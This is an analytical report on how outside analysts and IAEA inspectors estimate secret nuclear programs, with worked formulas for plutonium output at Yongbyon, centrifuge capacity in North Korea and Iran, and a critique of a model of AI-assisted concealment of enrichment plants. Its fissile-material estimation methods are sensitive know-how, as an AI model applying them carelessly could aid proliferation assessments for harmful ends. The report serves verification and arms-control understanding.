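Before 1991, analysts missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. In 2002 the US government said that Iraq was rebuilding it, but after the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991. The earlier failure probably contributed to the later one, because Iraq had hidden so much before that analysts were inclined to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In an October 2002 revision of his report, Albright wrote of "deep concern" that Iraq was making steady progress without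 inspectors in the country.

Such a record can show how analysts misjudged programs that later came to light, but not what share of all programs came to light. The list would contain 20 cases if 20 countries had secret programs and outsiders discovered all of them, or if 40 had them and outsiders discovered half. Estimates of how long programs stay hidden have the same problem, because the average leaves out programs that nobody has found.

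Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two separate surveys. If the surveys are independent:

estimated total = number in survey A × number in survey B ÷ number in both

Suppose intelligence agencies found 10 programs, inspectors found 6, and 5 were on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 12 programs. The two lists together contain 11, so one program would have escaped both. But inspectors often go where intelligence agencies send them, as they did in Iraq in 1991. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missed programs too low. Both groups may also miss the same small, well-hidden plants.

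Some evidence comes from people rather than sensors. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear material, and suggest that states could protect people who report violations. In Iraq a defector described the electromagnetic program, and in Syria someone obtained photographs from inside the reactor, but governments cannot count on getting such evidence in every country.

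Countries whose secrets came out after a change of policy or government are a better test. South Africa's records were consistent with its declared stock, within the margin of error. In Iraq after 2003, investigators found no active program. Syria's new government revealed tonnes of reactor fuel that inspectors had never seen. But other governments already suspected all three countries, so these cases are weak evidence about countries that nobody suspects.

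## North Korea: estimating plutonium and uranium at Yongbyon

The reactor that Syria hid at Al Kibar resembled one at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang, North Korea's capital. Foreign governments have watched the Yongbyon reactor since the 1980s. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons, so outsiders mainly want to know how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 and from July 2007 to April 2009 to check that certain facilities remained shut. Since then, the agency has relied on satellite images and published material, including photographs from North Korean state media.

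### Signs that the reactor is running

North Korea started the reactor in 1986. It runs on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry away the heat. Britain and France developed this type in the 1950s to make both plutonium and electricity. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the North Korean reactor's heat output as 20 to 30 MW. It is usually called the 5 MWe reactor, after its electrical output. The Institute for Science and International Security (2014) reports that North Korea adopted that name in the early 1990s, when it still denied making plutonium for weapons.

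Most of the reactor's heat ends up in cooling water, which flows into a river. *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, a joint study by the research organizations VERTIC, CNS and RUSI, uses this discharge as a sign that the reactor is running, along with vehicle traffic and thermal images. Winter images are especially useful. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) describes a snowy image from 5 December 2025 that shows hot water leaving the reactor's cooling system and steam rising from the turbine building.

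Flowing water alone is weaker evidence, because operators can run the pumps while the reactor is off. A second, larger reactor at Yongbyon, cooled by ordinary water, began discharging a strong flow in mid-October 2023. The IAEA did not infer that this reactor had started up until after a cold spell in mid-December, when ice melted in the river and steam rose from the outflow.

Satellites can also show when a reactor stops. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) lists eleven shutdowns of the 5 MWe reactor lasting a few days each, and one of up to 26 days, in the year to August 2024. If the short ones averaged three days, the reactor ran for about 300 days that year.

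The reactor's power is harder to determine. A reactor releasing 20 MW of heat into the river could warm half a tonne of water per second by about 10°C. An analyst would need both the flow rate and the temperature rise to calculate the power, and a picture of a plume gives neither precisely.

### From heat to plutonium

Power and operating time give an estimate of the plutonium in the fuel:

plutonium (grams) = thermal power (MW) × days at that power × 0.9

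The factor of 0.9 comes from the physics of the reactor. Producing 1 MW of heat for a day requires splitting about 1 gram of uranium. Each atom that splits releases two or three neutrons. One of these must split another atom to keep the reaction going, and in this type of reactor an average of nearly one more turns an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium. Albright says the factor can vary by up to 10 percent, depending on the plutonium's mix of isotopes.

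The formula gives these annual amounts:

| Days of operation | At 15 MW | At 20 MW | At 25 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 kg | 1.8 kg | 2.3 kg |
| 200 | 2.7 kg | 3.6 kg | 4.5 kg |
| 300 | 4.1 kg | 5.4 kg | 6.8 kg |

A good year therefore yields about 5 to 7 kg of plutonium, a little less than one significant quantity. A year with long shutdowns or low power could yield less than half as much.

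The same factor works for a full load of fuel if an analyst knows how much heat each tonne has released. When North Korea unloaded 48 tonnes of fuel in 1994, Albright assumed that each tonne had released between 400 and 800 megawatt-days, which gave about 17 to 33 kg of plutonium.

### Watching the steam plant

North Korea cannot use this plutonium in weapons until it reprocesses the fuel. It does this in the Radiochemical Laboratory, a building 180 meters long and six stories high. A coal-fired plant supplies the laboratory with steam, so analysts look for smoke from the plant's chimney and ash piling up in a nearby pond.

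These signs are ambiguous because the laboratory also uses steam to treat waste. When the steam plant ran in the summer of 2023, the IAEA thought this was consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. Analysts have also counted reprocessing campaigns differently. *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017), from the North Korea specialist website 38 North, inferred at least two campaigns between September 2016 and June 2017 from thermal images. The IAEA's list, as VERTIC, CNS and RUSI report it, has one full campaign in 2016 and a shorter one in 2018.

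The latest known reprocessing campaign began in late January 2025, and signs of activity continued until September. The IAEA observed steam and deliveries of chemicals. Burkhard and Bridges think the campaign produced 4 to 6 kg of plutonium, which is low for fuel from a reactor cycle that ran from July 2021 to August 2024. Three years at 15 MW for 200 days a year would produce about 8 kg, and three years at 20 MW for 300 days a year would produce about 16 kg. Either the aging reactor ran at very low power, North Korea separated only part of the plutonium, or the estimate is too low.

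### What the 1992 samples revealed

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in spring 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. To check this account, IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified metal.

Laboratories dated the plutonium in the wipes by the americium-241 that had built up in it as plutonium-241 decayed. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so t years after reprocessing the ratio is approximately:

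americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

A sample would contain about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 one year after separation, 10 after two years and 16 after three. Albright reports that the results indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, every sample should have given roughly the same date.

Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. Fuel accumulates more plutonium-240 the longer it stays in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same proportion of it. The proportions differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods too. North Korea said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this sort of explanation might account for a few discrepancies, but not for the glove-box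 results.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. North Korea might have separated a few tens of extra grams from a small research reactor, or several kilograms from the 5 MWe reactor. The larger amount depended on how much fuel North Korea had removed during a roughly 70-day shutdown in 1989. Albright calculated that half the fuel would have contained about 7 kg of plutonium and all of it about 14 kg. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* puts the undeclared total at no more than about 10 kg.

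Waste from reprocessing could have helped to determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had disguised shortly before the inspections. It had covered one with earth and plants. At the other, it had piled soil against a two-story building until the lower floor was underground. Inspectors who visited this building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, saw only one story.

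North Korea refused to let them return. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of both sites, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but in spring 1994 it unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors could not record where selected rods had been, which they needed to know to work out whether the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986.

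The reactor's graphite may still hold a record of its lifetime plutonium production, because neutrons change the isotopes of impurities in graphite. The National Academies cite reported errors as low as 2 percent for measurements of titanium. Jung (2025) describes a statistical method that uses isotope ratios to distinguish between histories in which North Korea unloaded the reactor different numbers of times. Using this record would require someone to take samples from inside the reactor.

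### Subtracting losses and tests

Estimates of total production also need adjusting for the plutonium that North Korea has lost or used. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, in *Verifying North Korea’s Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, modeled the reactor's history and estimated that it made 77 kg between 1986 and 2020, plus or minus 9. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI assume that reprocessing loses 15 percent. Outsiders do not know how much plutonium North Korea used in each of its six tests, but suppose that four of them used 5 kg each:

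77 kg produced − 12 kg lost − 20 kg used in tests = 45 kg remaining

If production was at the top of the range and each of the four tests used 3 kg, about 61 kg of plutonium would remain. If production was at the bottom and each test used 7 kg, about 30 kg would remain. Plutonium from the 2025 reprocessing campaign would add to these totals.

The newer light-water reactor may eventually add much more. Burkhard and Bridges think it could produce about 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, although it has probably not reached full power. Its fuel differs from the older reactor's, so the factor of 0.9 does not apply. Open Nuclear Network's *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* finds that output depends on the fuel's enrichment and how quickly North Korea replaces it. Outsiders do not know whether North Korea can reprocess this fuel.

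### The hall that Hecker saw

For years North Korea denied having any uranium enrichment program. On 12 November 2010, the North Koreans took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University to a building at Yongbyon. Hecker had been inside the building in February 2008, when it was part of a fuel factory. This time he looked down through an observation window at two long halls full of centrifuges.

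In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) reports that his hosts said they had begun building the enrichment plant in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit. They told him it had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades (groups of machines linked by pipes) and a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, and that it was making low-enriched uranium for the light-water reactor. Hecker calculated that the same capacity could produce up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged the cascades.

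Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were working, but there were far more than he and most other analysts had expected. Foreign analysts had failed to detect the plant even though it was in the middle of a site they had been watching for decades. Hecker worried that North Korea had another plant of equal or greater size elsewhere. He and Robert Carlin, who was also on the visit, later argued that North Korea must have had one, because engineers would have needed to test linked centrifuges before building a plant this large.

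### Kangson and the second plant at Yongbyon

One likely location was Kangson, near Pyongyang. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* (Lair and Lewis, 2025) cites a 2002 satellite image of a building under construction there. Lair and Lewis think North Korea completed the building in 2003, seven years before Hecker's visit. Its long central hall is about the same length as the original halls at Yongbyon and at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant whose director helped North Korea start its enrichment program.

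Other analysts were not convinced. In August 2024 the IAEA said only that Kangson shared features with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The next month North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, in a centrifuge hall, without giving its location. Carlin and Hecker wrote in *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (38 North, 2024) that Jeffrey Lewis placed the hall at Kangson, while another group of imagery analysts disagreed. By June 2025 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, was referring to the "Kangson enrichment plant".

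Grossi mentioned Kangson because a building with similar dimensions was going up at Yongbyon. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) followed the construction in satellite images. The frame was standing by 30 March 2025, and the roof was on by 11 June. Before the roof went on, analysts could see a large central hall with offices alongside. They later saw unusually tight security and six cooling units like those once visible at the first Yongbyon plant.

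Kim visited a new enrichment plant on 3 June 2026, and state media again published photographs. In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA compared these photographs with satellite images taken during construction and identified the plant as the new building at Yongbyon. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the plant has centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades. The IAEA also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January. According to Financial News (2026), the IAEA could not confirm the number of centrifuges or their performance.

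### Why floor area is a poor guide

Analysts had tried to estimate the new plant's output before they saw inside it. Lair and Lewis measured a central hall about 95 meters long and 24 meters wide. North Korea had packed centrifuges more tightly in its recent plants than in its older ones. Lair and Lewis therefore considered three arrangements, with 3,936, 4,592 or 5,248 machines, and called the largest a worst case.

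The June 2026 photographs suggested about 9,184 centrifuges by VERTIC's count, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. This is exactly twice the middle figure Lair and Lewis had calculated for a single floor. Satellite images taken at an angle had shown two rows of windows, but Burkhard and Bridges still described the center of the building as one high hall.

Even an exact count would not reveal the output. An analyst can estimate a plant's annual production from:

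highly enriched uranium (kg) = centrifuges × separative work units per centrifuge ÷ 215

The divisor follows from Lair and Lewis's figures. Hecker's calculation implies 200 and VERTIC's about 240, and the correct divisor depends partly on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. The output of each centrifuge affects the estimate much more. North Korean engineers told Hecker that each of theirs produced 4 units a year, which would probably require rotors made of a special high-strength steel. Carlin and Hecker warn that estimates would be four times too high if North Korea had to use aluminum instead.

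The next table applies these uncertainties to the new building.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges on each floor | 3,936 | 5,248 |
| Floors with centrifuges | 1 | 2 |
| Separative work units per centrifuge each year | 1 | 4 |
| Highly enriched uranium each year | 18 kg | 195 kg |

Someone who knew only the roof's dimensions could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than ten. Photographs from inside have removed much of the doubt about the number of centrifuges. Lair and Lewis also cite customs data on parts North Korea imported in the early 2000s, which fit the stronger type of centrifuge. But North Korea chose what to photograph, and Carlin and Hecker think Kim wants the United States to believe he has more than enough weapons.

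Outsiders also need to know how highly the plants enrich uranium and how long they have been running. A 2017 increase in heat at the first Yongbyon plant could have come from operation or maintenance. North Korea removed that plant's visible cooling units in 2020 and 2021, yet the IAEA later saw signs that it was still operating.

Plutonium is easier to estimate than enriched uranium because the heat a reactor has produced can be converted into the amount of plutonium in its fuel, using a factor known from physics. No comparable factor converts the roof area of an enrichment plant into kilograms of enriched uranium. For AI data centers, power draw can be converted into computing capacity at about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, but no known factor converts computing capacity into what a model can do.

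### How much North Korea may have

Published estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI list Hecker's 2021 estimate of 25 to 48 kg as total plutonium production. But the estimate comes from an interview about stockpiles, so it probably excludes plutonium used in tests.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Plutonium produced up to 2016 | 31–35 kg |
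| De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt | Plutonium produced up to 2020 | 68–86 kg |
| Carlin and Hecker | Plutonium stock in September 2024 | About 60 kg |
| Lair and Lewis | Annual capacity for highly enriched uranium in June 2025, without the new Yongbyon plant | 232 kg |
| VERTIC | Annual capacity for highly enriched uranium in June 2026, with the new plant fully running | About 375 kg |
| VERTIC | Highly enriched uranium that North Korea could have produced by the end of 2025 | Up to 1.8–2.6 tonnes |

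The annual capacity of 375 kg equals more than a dozen significant quantities. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) also reports VERTIC's figure. VERTIC assumes that every known plant makes weapons-grade uranium, although some of the plants' output probably goes into reactor fuel.

VERTIC had estimated North Korea's uranium stock at 280 kg to 2.1 tonnes at the end of 2023. Its *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* raises that estimate and drops some earlier scenarios because Kim's photographs from 2024 and 2025 showed densely packed halls. The new range is narrow but depends on the assumption that each centrifuge produces 3.7 to 4.7 units. If the real figure were a quarter of that, the stock would be about 450 to 650 kg. The range also covers only the plants that VERTIC knows about.

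Estimates of finished weapons also depend on assumptions about how much material each one contains. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts the arsenal at about 60 warheads, with enough material for at least 90 more, according to Straight Arrow's *Analysts uncovered North Korea’s largest nuclear expansion yet*. In April 2026, Grossi spoke of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026).

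On 18 November 2026 Grossi announced that North Korea had again extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) identifies the plant as the original one, which Hecker visited. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that construction had been under way since mid-September and that the exterior was complete by late October.

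## Iran: finding centrifuge plants

North Korea showed its first known centrifuge plant to an American visitor. Iran built two in secret, at Natanz and Fordow, and others discovered each one before Iran described it to inspectors. The inspectors later gained regular access. By June 2025 they could account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms, but they have not seen it since.

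### A plant that could pass for a warehouse

A centrifuge is a sealed cylinder with a rotor that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The spin pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall, so the machine can release one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. A plant links hundreds or thousands of these machines and passes the gas from one group to the next.

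A diffusion plant must compress and cool its gas at every stage, whereas a centrifuge uses electricity mainly to keep a rotor turning in a near vacuum. The gas in the centrifuge is also at a lower pressure than the surrounding air, so a small leak lets air in and very little uranium out.

To compare the two methods fairly, suppose that each plant makes ten significant quantities a year, or about 278 kg of uranium at 90 percent. At 215 separative work units per kilogram, the figure used for North Korea, this takes about 60,000 units. A diffusion plant would need:

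60,000 × 2,500 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 17 MW

The centrifuge plant that the National Academies describe would need 0.3 MW.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per separative work unit | 2,500 kWh | About 44 kWh |
| Power for ten significant quantities a year | About 17 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Floor area | 180,000 square meters at K-25, a larger plant | 10,000 square meters |
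| Routine releases | Much larger | 0.01 to 1 gram of highly enriched uranium a year |

The little uranium hexafluoride that escapes is hard to recognize because it quickly turns into compounds that also occur in nature. Only particles with an unusual share of uranium-235 point to enrichment. The National Academies note that a burst pipe or a group of failing centrifuges could release much more, but observers cannot rely on such accidents.

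These figures assume 10,000 centrifuges that each produce 6 units a year, for a total of 60,000. Iran's first model, the IR-1, produces less than 1 unit a year, so Iran needed far more machines and floor space for the same output, which made its first plant easier to notice.

### Natanz, 2002

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. American agencies had probably noticed the site already, because they were tracking Iran's purchases of centrifuge equipment.

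That December Albright and a colleague, Corey Hinderstein, published commercial satellite images of Natanz and argued that it was a centrifuge plant. Iran was building two very large halls in open pits, and the satellite had photographed them before workers covered them with earth. A year or two later, images would have shown little more than some surface buildings and bare ground.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with more than 100 of a planned 1,000 centrifuges in place. Iran intended to put over 50,000 in the underground halls.

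Iran argued that it had not yet been required to report the plant. Under the rule it then followed, a state normally had to send design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003, Iran agreed to a stricter version, which requires a report as soon as a state decides to build. It has since stopped applying that version more than once, most recently in February 2021.

People revealed the location of the Natanz plant, satellite images showed its likely purpose, and a visit confirmed that purpose. The images would have been much less useful to someone who had to search all of Iran for the plant.

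### Dust at Kalaye Electric

Inspectors also wanted to know whether Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium before building Natanz, because it would have had to report such tests. They then focused on Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that the exiles had named. Iran said workers there had only made centrifuge parts.

Iran did not let inspectors wipe surfaces at Kalaye for uranium particles until August 2003, and by then it had renovated the building. The wipes still picked up both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride between 1998 and 2002.

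The dust had exposed a real secret, but the highly enriched particles in it could easily have misled the inspectors into concluding that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. It had bought centrifuge equipment from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some of its own centrifuge parts to sample. The results largely supported Iran's explanation, so Iran probably had not made bomb-grade uranium.

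Sampling later exposed older activities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) covers three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, with signs of undeclared nuclear material that Iran never credibly explained. The agency linked them to an organized secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors again needed to know which buildings to visit. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named Turquzabad in 2018, several months before inspectors took samples there.

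### Fordow and the argument from size

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom, and American officials said they had been watching it for years.

Satellites could photograph the tunnel entrances and the rock dug out of them, but countries dig tunnels for many reasons. The three governments did not publish the evidence that linked these tunnels to centrifuges. Later press accounts credit a human source working for Britain with an important part of that evidence. After the announcement, Iran said that it had begun the plant in 2007, but the IAEA found old satellite images that showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

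President Barack Obama argued that the plant's size did not fit a peaceful program. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges. If each produced one separative work unit a year, a generous figure for an IR-1, the plant's output could be 3,000 units a year. The table compares that output with two possible uses.

| Use | Separative work needed | Time at Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fuel for a large power reactor | About 100,000 units | 33 years |
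| One significant quantity, from natural uranium | About 6,000 units | 2 years |
| One significant quantity, from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent | About 1,500 units | 6 months |

Iran replied that it had built Fordow as a reserve. Foreign governments were threatening to bomb Natanz, and a plant under a mountain would keep enrichment going if they did.

Fordow was too small to fuel a power reactor, but this is weaker evidence of a weapons purpose than Obama suggested. Natanz, with about 8,000 centrifuges in 2009, could not have fueled one either, so Fordow's size does not rule out that it was meant as a backup. Iran's secrecy is stronger evidence, because a backup plant can deter an attack on the main one only if the attacker knows about it, and Iran could have declared Fordow and still built it under a mountain. Israel and the United States later bombed both plants, which supports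 Iran's claim that it feared an attack but does not show what it intended to make at Fordow.

Inspectors began visiting Fordow in October 2009. Iran revised the plant's declared purpose several times and later used it to enrich uranium to 20 percent and then 60 percent. In January 2023, wipes from the plant contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, a change that no instrument outside the mountain would have detected. Iran called the higher enrichment an unintended fluctuation.

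### What inspectors could measure

In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), this monitoring and the Additional Protocol together cost about €10.4 million a year.

The basic measurement is a weight. Inspectors put a cylinder of hexafluoride on a scale, subtract the weight of the empty cylinder and take a small sample for a laboratory. Uranium makes up about 67 percent of hexafluoride by weight, so:

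uranium-235 (kg) = hexafluoride (kg) × 0.67 × enrichment

A cylinder containing 30 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60 percent would hold about 12 kg of uranium-235, nearly half a significant quantity. Inspectors also compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves it as product and waste. A mismatch may mean that material is missing, though a little always stays in the pipes.

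Other equipment monitors the plant between visits. Seals show whether anyone has opened a cylinder or a valve, and cameras record people moving equipment. An enrichment monitor sits on a pipe and counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits. Pressure and temperature sensors indicate how much gas is in the pipe. Together, the gamma-ray count and the amount of gas give the enrichment without waiting for laboratory results.

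Inspectors also tracked the production of centrifuge parts, because a state needs spare centrifuges before it can equip a hidden plant. They lost this information before any other kind. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran abandoned its commitments in steps between May 2019 and February 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and monitors that the IAEA had installed under the agreement.

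The IAEA does not expect to re-establish how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors who return to a store of uranium can weigh it and compare the result with their records. They can also count the centrifuges in a hall, but they have no record of how many Iran made while production was unmonitored, so they cannot tell whether there are more elsewhere.

### Ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick

Inspectors could still visit the declared plants, which contained more than 20,000 centrifuges in mid-2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the total stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 440.9 kg (by uranium weight) was uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' past output.

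In significant quantities of 25 kg of uranium-235, the 60 percent stock comes to:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The unverified 8 kg is about a fifth of the amount needed for one bomb. Grossi said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

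Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for every kilogram of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment that falls to 0.67 kg, and at weapons grade to 0.11 kg. A hidden plant that enriched 60 percent material to weapons grade could therefore be much smaller than Fordow and would be even harder to find.

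The stock also grew by 32.3 kg between 17 May and 13 June 2025, about 1.2 kg a day. At that rate, Iran was adding a significant quantity every five weeks. PBS reports that the IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

### Losing track

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant at Isfahan, where it already had a large nuclear complex. Inspectors planned to visit the new plant on 13 June, but canceled when Israel attacked Iran that day.

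The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The next table gives the date inspectors last checked each item.

| What they checked | Last check |
|---|---|
| Making of centrifuges | February 2021 |
| Enrichment monitors | June 2022 |
| Main plant at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
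| Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| New plant at Isfahan | Never |

Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when an unbroken chain of visits, seals and recordings connects the last measurement to the present. The Korea Times (2026) explains that an agency that goes long enough without oversight loses track of the material itself. On the day Israel attacked, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer of material, but the agency has received no such declaration.

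The cylinders could be where they were, buried under rubble, or in another province. Iran could also have enriched some of the uranium further. The uncertainty about the 60 percent stock has therefore grown from a fifth of a significant quantity to more than ten significant quantities.

Satellite images have reduced the uncertainty only slightly. They showed extensive damage at Natanz, and the IAEA used them to infer very significant damage at Fordow. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The vehicles might have been removing cylinders, clearing debris or reinforcing the entrance. The agency asked to go in and check, and Iran replied that the site had been the target of illegal attacks.

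Diplomacy nearly restored access. Grossi and Araghchi agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's program. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran, and the agency again stopped its work there. In early June inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which does not hold the missing uranium.

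The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a resolution statement from September, criticizes Iran for allowing no inspections in the latest reporting period. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

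On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it did not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reaches the same view and recommends close attention to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge program. The agency has known for 17 months that Iran had built or at least planned a plant, but it still cannot locate it. Under the stricter reporting rule, the agency would have received design information when Iran decided to build.

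Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Grossi said that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, ruled out inspections while Iran was under threat of attack and the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to the state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026). *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported the same position on 30 November.

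Iran has a point about the bombing, which interrupted inspections twice and gave it a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. But the bombing does not explain why inspectors had no access to undamaged sites. In June 2026 the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had not damaged. Inspectors had been unable to visit ten of them, and the other three were the units at Bushehr.

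### A model of AI-assisted concealment

AI might make such plants harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) suggests that language models could replace some of the experts a weapons program needs, and that 3D printing could replace some of the imported parts that give programs away. AI could also help find the plants, for example by searching satellite images and trade records.

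Their model gives each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and rises in two steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The gap between the scores determines the chance of catching a secret program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (concealment − detection)))

In Allison and Herzog's model, the chance of detecting a secret program is close to 100 percent when detection is far ahead of concealment, and falls to 10 percent when concealment is far ahead. They assume that states attempt a secret program at a rate of one every 20 years, and add up the attempts that would escape detection over a decade. They also test a crash program that raises the detection score by 32 points in six years and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between detection and concealment.

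| Scenario | Concealment doubles every | Concealment overtakes detection in year | Undetected attempts in a decade | With the crash program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A value of 0.40 means a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. If more states try once they see that concealment is succeeding, the figure for the last scenario rises to 1.44 attempts without the crash program.

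Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic and say it is not meant to predict anything. That is the right way to read it, because the results follow almost directly from the inputs. Without the crash program or the extra attempts, a shortcut reproduces all three figures to within 0.01:

undetected attempts ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which concealment is ahead

So the model's result depends mostly on when one assumed curve crosses another. Nobody can measure the starting scores, but they strongly affect the result. If concealment started at 10 instead of 20, it would not overtake detection within the decade in the limited scenario, and the result would fall from 0.17 to less than 0.01. The growth rates are taken from elsewhere. The fastest is based on the pace of AI progress, but an AI model that doubles its performance on some set of tasks does not necessarily make a centrifuge plant twice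 as easy to hide.

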